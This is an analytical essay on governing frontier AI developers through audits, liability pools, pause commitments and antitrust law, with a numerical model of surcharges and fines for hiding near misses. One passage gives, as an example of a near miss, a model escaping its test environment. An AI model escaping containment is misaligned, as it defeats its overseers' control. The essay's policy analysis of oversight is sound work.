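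Supporters reply that the government can discipline verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that licensed private bodies compete to certify developers. These bodies would audit developers once a year and withdraw certification from those that break the rules. The government would periodically review each body and revoke its licence if it ignored violations. Certified developers would be immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that later sponsored SB 813.

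Weil answers that a government able to judge whether verifiers are too lenient would need much of the expertise it lacked when it turned to private verifiers. This is partly right, but retesting a sample of models takes less work than testing them all, so a small agency could catch some lenient verifiers. The agency could not learn much from pass rates, however. With only about five large developers, a verifier might audit two, and two passes could mean either that the verifier was lenient or that both developers were careful.

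Weil would make insurers the verifiers, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Another solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and for the agency to assign verifiers at random, so that a developer could not reward a lenient one. The fee would have to be compulsory, because a developer that expected a strict verifier would otherwise decline to join.

Other legislatures have gone further than California in making audits compulsory.

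| Law or proposal | Developers' duty | Use of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | None | Relevant but not conclusive in court |
| Connecticut pilot, enacted spring 2026 | None stated; the state may approve up to five verifiers | Certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it |
| Illinois SB 315, passed by the legislature in 2026 | A yearly audit for large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary |
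| Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026 | An audit twice a year by a licensed verifier | A federal centre reviews results and can refer cases for enforcement |

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, replaced the federal draft and would also make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Several trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to an earlier California proposal, arguing that auditors of AI systems barely existed and had no agreed procedures. The shortage is real, although the associations have an interest in delaying regulation, and compulsory audits are of little use if the only available auditors are inexperienced or depend on one client. SB 813 could help by setting qualifications before other laws make audits compulsory. The Office of Sen. Jerry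 McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as the first such law in the United States, taking effect on 1 January 2027.

### Staying out, and promising to pause only with a lead

A developer can also stay out of the Forum. It still benefits from the Forum's published guidance and from whatever trust its members earn, as chemical companies outside Responsible Care did, but it misses the confidential exchange of jailbreaks. The Forum plans to test voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing more widely should make the public safer, because a criminal will use whichever model is easiest to exploit, but it would also remove one of the few reasons for a non-member to join.

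Developers are most tempted to stay out when members must promise a large sacrifice, such as stopping work on a dangerous model. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

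The old promise let rivals free-ride. Suppose there are two developers, and a pause by either one makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 4 to each of them. If only one pauses, it loses sales worth 6, of which its rival gains 4. The company that pauses ends up 2 worse off, and its rival ends up 8 better off. If both pause, each loses only 2 in sales and gains 8 from the lower risk, so each ends up 6 better off. Both prefer a joint pause to no pause, but each would do better still if only the other paused.

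The new condition removes this opportunity, but it may also mean that no one pauses. If several developers promise to stop only when they have a lead of, say, six months, and the leader is two months ahead, none of them has to stop. A close race is also when developers are most likely to cut corners. Anthropic could argue that a company would probably not have kept the old promise while its rivals overtook it, and that a promise it will keep is worth more. Even so, a better promise would be to pause when rivals agree to do the same, so that each company's restraint gives the others a reason to pause. The companies would need to discuss their plans and verify one another's pauses, perhaps through embedded evaluators.

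### The limits that antitrust law sets

Such talks could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which can include agreements to delay products. In September 2026 AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). To win, they will generally have to show that the companies agreed with one another, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. An agreement is harder to distinguish from separate decisions when executives publicly endorse each other's proposals.

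Different kinds of cooperation carry different legal risks. A warning about a jailbreak does not affect prices or release dates. A common test is probably safe too, as long as each developer decides for itself what to do with the result. A common threshold is riskier. Suppose five developers agree not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. If four have models that score around 30 and the fifth has one that scores 55, the agreement blocks only their strongest rival's model. More generally, according to AI Central, a company that helps to set a threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes.

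Shared security work can also restrict access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure, and only its members received access to a preview of the model. An article in ProMarket argued that this arrangement might violate the Sherman Act. Among the Forum's six members, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so the two companies have a financial reason not to criticise each other's safety.

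In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew federal guidelines that described some kinds of collaboration between competitors that antitrust authorities would normally not challenge. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May, but AI Central found that they had not issued one. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested protecting research collaborations whose members together hold less than 25% of the market. This would not protect a collaboration among the largest developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold far more than that.

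Lawyers disagree about how much this uncertainty should deter cooperation. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Ball thinks that companies risk breaking the law if they exchange safety information directly, and that the government or a private body should act as an intermediary. The Forum already plays this role for its members, under rules intended to keep the exchange lawful. SB 813 offers another venue, because the working groups that advise California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies.

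In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. One suggested answer was that no exemption is necessary, because the law can already recognise genuine, narrowly designed safety measures.

Antitrust law also weakens the remedies against free-riding, as it did in Responsible Care. If leading competitors jointly exclude a company for hiding its findings, they risk a lawsuit, even if the company deserved it. A member that would rather not share can also use the law as an excuse, because its rivals can't easily tell whether its lawyers really objected. A public authority could solve both problems by writing the disclosure rules and penalising companies that break them, so that competitors don't have to punish each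 other.

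## Setting penalties for a pool of five AI developers

A public authority or insurer that punishes a careless or secretive developer has to decide how large the penalty should be. Economists have worked out the principles for penalizing polluters, criminals and teams of workers, and this section applies them to AI developers using an example with invented numbers.

Five identical developers each have $5 billion of assets and a 1% chance a year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage. A developer can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $60 million a year on precautions, such as longer testing. This prevents $100 million of expected harm a year (0.5% of $20 billion), so society gains a net $40 million a year from each developer that takes these precautions. The developers care only about expected profit, and courts make them pay for accidents whether or not they were careless.

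### Why a developer on its own does not spend the money

Each developer can lose only $5 billion, so it is judgment-proof for the other three-quarters of the damage. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this weakens the incentive to be careful. The precautions would save the developer $25 million a year (0.5% of $5 billion) but cost $60 million, so it doesn't take them. It would take them only if it stood to lose at least $12 billion, because 0.5% of $12 billion is $60 million.

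Shavell found that the problem is less severe if courts hold only careless injurers liable. A careless developer would then expect to lose $50 million a year, while a careful one would pay $60 million for precautions and owe no damages. The developer in the example would still choose to be careless, but one with just over $6 billion would be careful. This rule requires courts to know which precautions were reasonable, and it gives developers a reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

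Developers with so little to lose would not join a pool voluntarily either. If the five split every loss equally, each would expect to pay $200 million a year when all were careless and $160 million, including precautions, when all were careful. Staying outside costs a developer $50 million, so none would join unless the law required it, as Trout proposes.

### What an equal pool changes

Suppose the law makes the five share every loss equally. After an accident each pays $4 billion, and the victims receive the full $20 billion. But the developer that caused the accident now loses $4 billion instead of $5 billion, so precautions save it only $20 million a year. Trout describes insurance as a contest between the moral hazard that cover creates and the care that insurers induce. In this pool, moral hazard reduces the reward for care by just $5 million a year, but the pool has to add another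 $40 million to that reward to make the developer careful.

The other four members might press the developer to take precautions, because each of them also saves $20 million a year if it does, or $80 million in total. Without the pool they would save nothing, apart from any benefit to the industry's reputation. Shavell notes that making other parties liable reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer.

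The economist Joseph Stiglitz used similar reasoning in 1990 to explain how lenders to poor villagers could get their money back. Neighbours who guarantee one another's loans have a reason to watch how the money is spent, and they can do this more easily than a bank can. But a prudent villager sometimes has to pay a reckless neighbour's debt. AI developers understand one another's technology better than most outsiders do, but unlike villagers, they can't easily see what the others are doing, so they would need a right to inspect one another's laboratories.

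The other four members would also be tempted to leave the inspecting to one another. If it costs $30 million a year to monitor one developer well, no member will pay that alone to save $20 million. If the four split the cost, each pays $7.5 million and gains a net $12.5 million. Monitoring that costs more than $40 million a year per developer isn't worth doing, because it costs more than society gains from the precautions.

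### Why a larger retention is not enough

The pool could instead make the developer at fault pay more of the damage. The developer would need a $12 billion retention if the other members paid everything above that. If it also paid a fifth of the damage above its retention, a $10 billion retention would be enough, because its share of the other $10 billion would be $2 billion. Both retentions are more than the developer owns. The largest it can pay is $5 billion, which brings the saving from precautions back to $25 million.

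A related problem arises when nobody can tell who caused an accident, for example because criminals combined several companies' models. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies groups whose members produce one result together. A member will make the right effort only if it bears 100% of the effect of that effort on the result. But if five members divide exactly what the group gains or loses, their shares must add up to 100%, so an equal split gives each of them 20%.

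Holmström's solution is an outsider who can collect more from the group than the harm costs, or pay the group less than it earns. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives a venture capitalist as an example of this "budget-breaker". VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes one such scheme, which pays every member a fixed sum if the group achieves the best possible result and nothing otherwise. Each of the five developers would have to lose $12 billion after an accident that none of them could be shown to have caused. Of that $60 billion, the victims would receive $20 billion and an outsider $40 billion, but the five developers together own only $25 billion.

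Other schemes keep the money within the group. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, analyses a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one when the result is bad. In the example, four developers chosen at random would pay $5 billion each and the fifth nothing. Each would still lose $4 billion on average, but a member that feared bankruptcy would take more care. The scheme would bankrupt four developers after one accident, so a government probably would not allow it.

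*Joint Production in Teams* shows that a group can generally keep the money among its members and still give them the right incentives if it measures enough separate results. The minimum number of measures is the total number of decisions the members make divided by one less than the number of members. Five developers that each decide how careful and how candid to be make ten decisions, and 10 / 4 is 2.5, so the group needs at least three measures. Accidents are too rare to provide them, but inspections, tests and reports of near misses might.

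### A surcharge for neglect

A developer's assets limit what it can pay after an accident, but the pool can avoid this limit by punishing neglect before it causes one. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from using their time and money in another way. Offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The chance and size of the punishment deter them.

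A careless pool member saves $60 million a year on precautions but adds $20 million to its expected share of the damage, so it gains $40 million. If inspectors detect neglect one time in four, the surcharge must be at least $160 million for each year of neglect, because a quarter of $160 million is $40 million. In general:

minimum surcharge = (cost of precautions − what they save the developer) / chance of detection

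A developer with $5 billion can pay $160 million, though it could never pay $12 billion after an accident.

Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive but fining them is cheap. If inspectors detected neglect only one time in eight, a surcharge of $320 million would deter a developer equally well, and the pool would save money on inspections. But a developer with $5 billion can't pay more than that, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.8% to keep the expected penalty at $40 million. Becker also showed that offenders who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, and some founders of AI companies may be like this. He added that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very high. If a surcharge of $320 million made inspectors similarly reluctant, so that they reported neglect only one time in ten, the expected penalty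 would fall to $32 million.

Setting the surcharge at $160 million depends on knowing what the precautions cost. If they cost one developer $70 million instead of $60 million, they are still worth taking because they prevent $100 million of harm, but the surcharge is too small to make the developer take them. The pool could instead base the surcharge on the harm to others, which is $80 million a year. At a detection rate of one in four, the surcharge would be $320 million, and the developer would take any precaution that prevented the same harm for less than $100 million.

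A surcharge far above the harm could force a developer to spend $130 million to prevent $100 million of harm. David Friedman's *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (1981) treats punishment equal to the harm and punishment just large enough to deter as special cases of a more general rule, which also counts the cost of changing the punishment. (He is not the Friedman who proposed shared residual liability.) For the five developers, a harm-based charge is safer when the pool can estimate the harm but is unsure what precautions cost.

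The pool must also decide who receives the surcharge. If the money lowers all five members' premiums, the offender gets a fifth of it back, so the surcharge has to rise from $160 million to $200 million. If the other four members share $160 million, each gains $40 million from a finding of neglect and so has a reason to want one even when the developer was careful. Paying the money to the government or an independent research fund avoids both problems, because the recipient is outside the pool, like the outsider in Holmström's model.

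### A fine for hiding a near miss

The pool also needs to know about near misses, such as a model that gets out of a test environment but does no damage. Suppose a developer that reports a near miss pays $50 million more in premiums, and the pool discovers one in ten concealed near misses. The fine for concealment must exceed $500 million for the expected fine to be larger than the extra premium. If the pool also charges the extra premium when it discovers the concealment, the fine need only exceed $450 million.

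Reporting a near miss can cost a developer more than the premium. If the developer expects the report to add $100 million to what it pays in lawsuits, the fine for hiding the near miss must exceed $1.5 billion. The developer must also be able to pay the fine. A start-up with $300 million would expect to lose only $30 million by hiding a near miss, so it would do so however large the fine was.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes offenders who can't pay from those who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A higher fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but it has no effect on a company that already stands to lose everything it owns. For the start-up, the pool would have to discover at least one concealed near miss in six. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who would not be careful if only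 their money were at stake, though he notes that imprisonment is costly for society. A law could make executives personally liable for concealing near misses.

### When inspectors make mistakes

The example so far assumes that inspectors sometimes miss neglect but never accuse a careful developer. False accusations weaken the surcharge's effect because careful developers sometimes pay it too. Suppose inspectors detect real neglect 25% of the time and wrongly report it in a careful developer 5% of the time. Neglect then raises the chance of paying by only 20 percentage points, and the surcharge must rise to $200 million.

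| Chance of a false alarm | Surcharge needed | What a careful developer expects to pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $160 million | $0 |
| 5% | $200 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $267 million | $27 million |
| 15% | $400 million | $60 million |
| 20% | $800 million | $160 million |

If the false-alarm rate is 25%, no surcharge can deter neglect, because inspectors accuse careful and careless developers equally often. A second inspection is probably better than a larger surcharge. If a second team confirms 80% of the correct findings and 20% of the false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 10% falls to 2%, while the chance of detecting neglect falls only from 25% to 20%. The surcharge needed is then $222 million, and a careful developer expects to pay about $4 million a year instead of $27 million.

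If the rules don't define a near miss clearly, a developer facing a $500 million fine for failing to report one will report every minor fault, as long as minor reports don't raise its premium. The staff who read the reports may then miss the important ones.

### Members who go easy on one another

Members may agree not to report one another. Each careless developer adds $20 million a year to every member's expected payments, including its own. The table shows how much each member of such a pact gains if they all stop taking precautions and the inspectors never penalise them.

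| Members in the pact | Gain for each member | Gain for each if the state pays half of all damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $0 | $30 million |
| 4 | −$20 million | $20 million |
| 5 | −$40 million | $10 million |

When the pool pays for all the damage, only a pact between two members is profitable. It costs each of the other three $40 million a year, so they have a strong reason to stop it. Requiring votes from three of the other four members to impose a surcharge, rather than all four, can help. A careless developer then needs two allies to block the surcharge instead of one, and a pact of three gains nothing. The rule would be weaker if one member owned a large stake in another, since the owner would also share in that company's savings.

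If members expect the government to pay half the damage, even a pact of all five is profitable, so no member has a reason to object. Each would gain only $10 million, but the expected cost to taxpayers would rise by $250 million a year. The government would then have to set and enforce the penalties, because the members couldn't be trusted to.

A penalty on the whole group can also encourage collusion. If every member lost $160 million whenever inspectors found neglect at one of them, each would press the others to be careful. But once one had been careless, all five would gain by hiding it. A surcharge on the offender alone does not give the others this reason to help hide the neglect.

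### Expulsion

If membership is voluntary, a careless developer might welcome expulsion. It expects to pay $120 million a year in a pool with four careful members, even before any surcharge, but only $50 million outside. The threat of expulsion therefore works only if the law bars developers from operating without cover.

The other members might not carry out the threat even then. With a careless member in the pool, each careful member expects to pay $120 million a year for accidents. If they expel it, the remaining four split only the cost of their own accidents and expect to pay $100 million each. Expulsion therefore saves each of them only $20 million a year. A lawsuit, or a disruption to customers that damages confidence in the industry, could easily cost them more.

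The threat of expulsion doesn't have to be certain to deter neglect. If expulsion would cost the developer $2 billion and inspectors detect neglect one time in four, the threat works if the developer thinks the pool would expel it in at least 8% of detected cases. But a pool that does nothing after detecting serious neglect may lose even that much credibility.

The pool could use milder penalties instead. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* suggests responding to broken safety conditions with higher premiums, reduced cover or higher retentions, so that a member doesn't lose all its cover over a technical mistake. In the example, only the higher premium helps much. A higher retention that raised the developer's loss from $4 billion to the $5 billion it owns would increase the reward for care by only $5 million a year, and reducing its cover could leave victims unpaid.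 A regulator could also delay the developer's next model. If a month's delay costs $160 million in profit, it deters neglect as much as the higher premium does. The other members shouldn't decide on a delay, because they would gain the customers that the developer lost.

### Inspectors paid by the companies they inspect

An inspector that depends on a developer's fees may go easy on it. If that reduces the chance of detection from one in four to one in ten, the surcharge must rise from $160 million to $400 million. The higher surcharge also makes a lenient inspector more valuable to the developer, which could reduce the chance of detection further.

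The pool could check the inspectors instead. Suppose an inspector earns $6 million a year from each of the five developers, and a developer drops the inspector whenever it reports neglect at that developer. A second team rechecks some of the inspector's work, and if it finds that the inspector ignored neglect, the inspector loses all five contracts, worth $30 million a year. If the second team always finds what the inspector ignored, the inspector does better to report honestly when the pool rechecks more than one inspection in five.

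If the pool hired and assigned its own inspectors, the inspectors would depend on the five developers as a group. That is acceptable as long as the group pays for the damage its members cause. If the members expect the government to pay for half of it, they would prefer lenient inspectors, so a public authority should do the hiring.

### Collateral, premiums in advance and protection for honest reports

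Collateral is money or securities that a developer deposits with the pool, which can keep them if the developer fails to pay. The deposit keeps the money available to the pool, but it doesn't increase what the developer can lose, because it comes out of the same $5 billion. A developer that borrows $3 billion against its data centres and spends it on a model that fails has only $2 billion left for victims. Precautions then save it only $10 million a year, and it can't pay its $4 billion share of an accident. If it had already deposited the $4 billion, the pool would be sure of payment.

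Collateral is better suited to securing fines than to covering a catastrophe, because large deposits are expensive. If the developer could earn six percentage points more by investing the money in its business, a $4 billion deposit would cost it $240 million a year, much more than the $40 million that society gains from its precautions. A $500 million deposit, roughly enough to secure the fine for concealment, would cost only $30 million a year.

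A rule that developers must own enough to pay for the worst accident has a similar problem. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million of assets would exclude some who would willingly pay the $100,000. A $12 billion minimum would exclude all five developers in our example, though each could easily pay $100 million a year to cover the harm expected from a careful developer.

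A premium paid in advance charges for that expected harm directly. The fair annual premium for full cover is $100 million for a careful developer and $200 million for a careless one. The $100 million difference exceeds the cost of the precautions, so the developer takes them, provided the pool can see whether it has done so. Shavell reached this result for compulsory insurance in general. Full cover leads people to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe it, but removes their reason to take care if the insurer can't. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005), he compared such cover with minimum asset rules and warned that both can keep people with few assets out of an activity.

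Because accidents are so rare, the premium has to depend on inspections. If inspectors detect neglect only one time in four, a careless developer expects to pay $125 million, just $25 million more than a careful one, so the pool would need an additional surcharge. If prepaid cover pays for the whole accident, the developer no longer saves $20 million a year in its own losses by being careful, so the total surcharge for detected neglect must be $240 million instead of $160 million. Prepayment ensures that the money is available, but the developer should still pay part of any accident itself.

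If the pool raises premiums less for honest reports, the fine for concealment can be smaller. Suppose an honest report raised the premium by $15 million instead of $50 million, and the pool still charged the full $50 million increase when it discovered a concealed near miss. The fine would then need to exceed only $100 million. If honest reports didn't raise the premium at all, even a small fine would work, but the pool would lose one way to charge more to developers that often have near misses. It could instead waive the increase only for developers that fix the fault within, say, 90 days.

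The pool can be generous to a developer that reports because the report may help the others. If a report lets each of the other four cut its chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points for a year, it prevents $80 million of expected harm. The $50 million premium increase, by contrast, only moves money between members.

The developer's retention also affects whether it reports incidents. According to the memo on AI insurance, badly set cost-sharing can make companies delay reporting. A developer that has to pay the first $100 million of any incident has a reason to deal with small ones quietly. Pools can prevent this by charging nothing for prompt notice and reducing cover for late notice, but victims should still receive the full amount, and the pool should recover the difference from the developer.

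Legal protection for employees who report concealment is meant to raise the chance of detection instead. Injured workers in Ontario had little such protection when employers pressed them not to claim. If protection raised the pool's chance of discovering a concealed near miss from one in ten to one in four, the fine would need to exceed only $200 million, which even the start-up with $300 million could pay.
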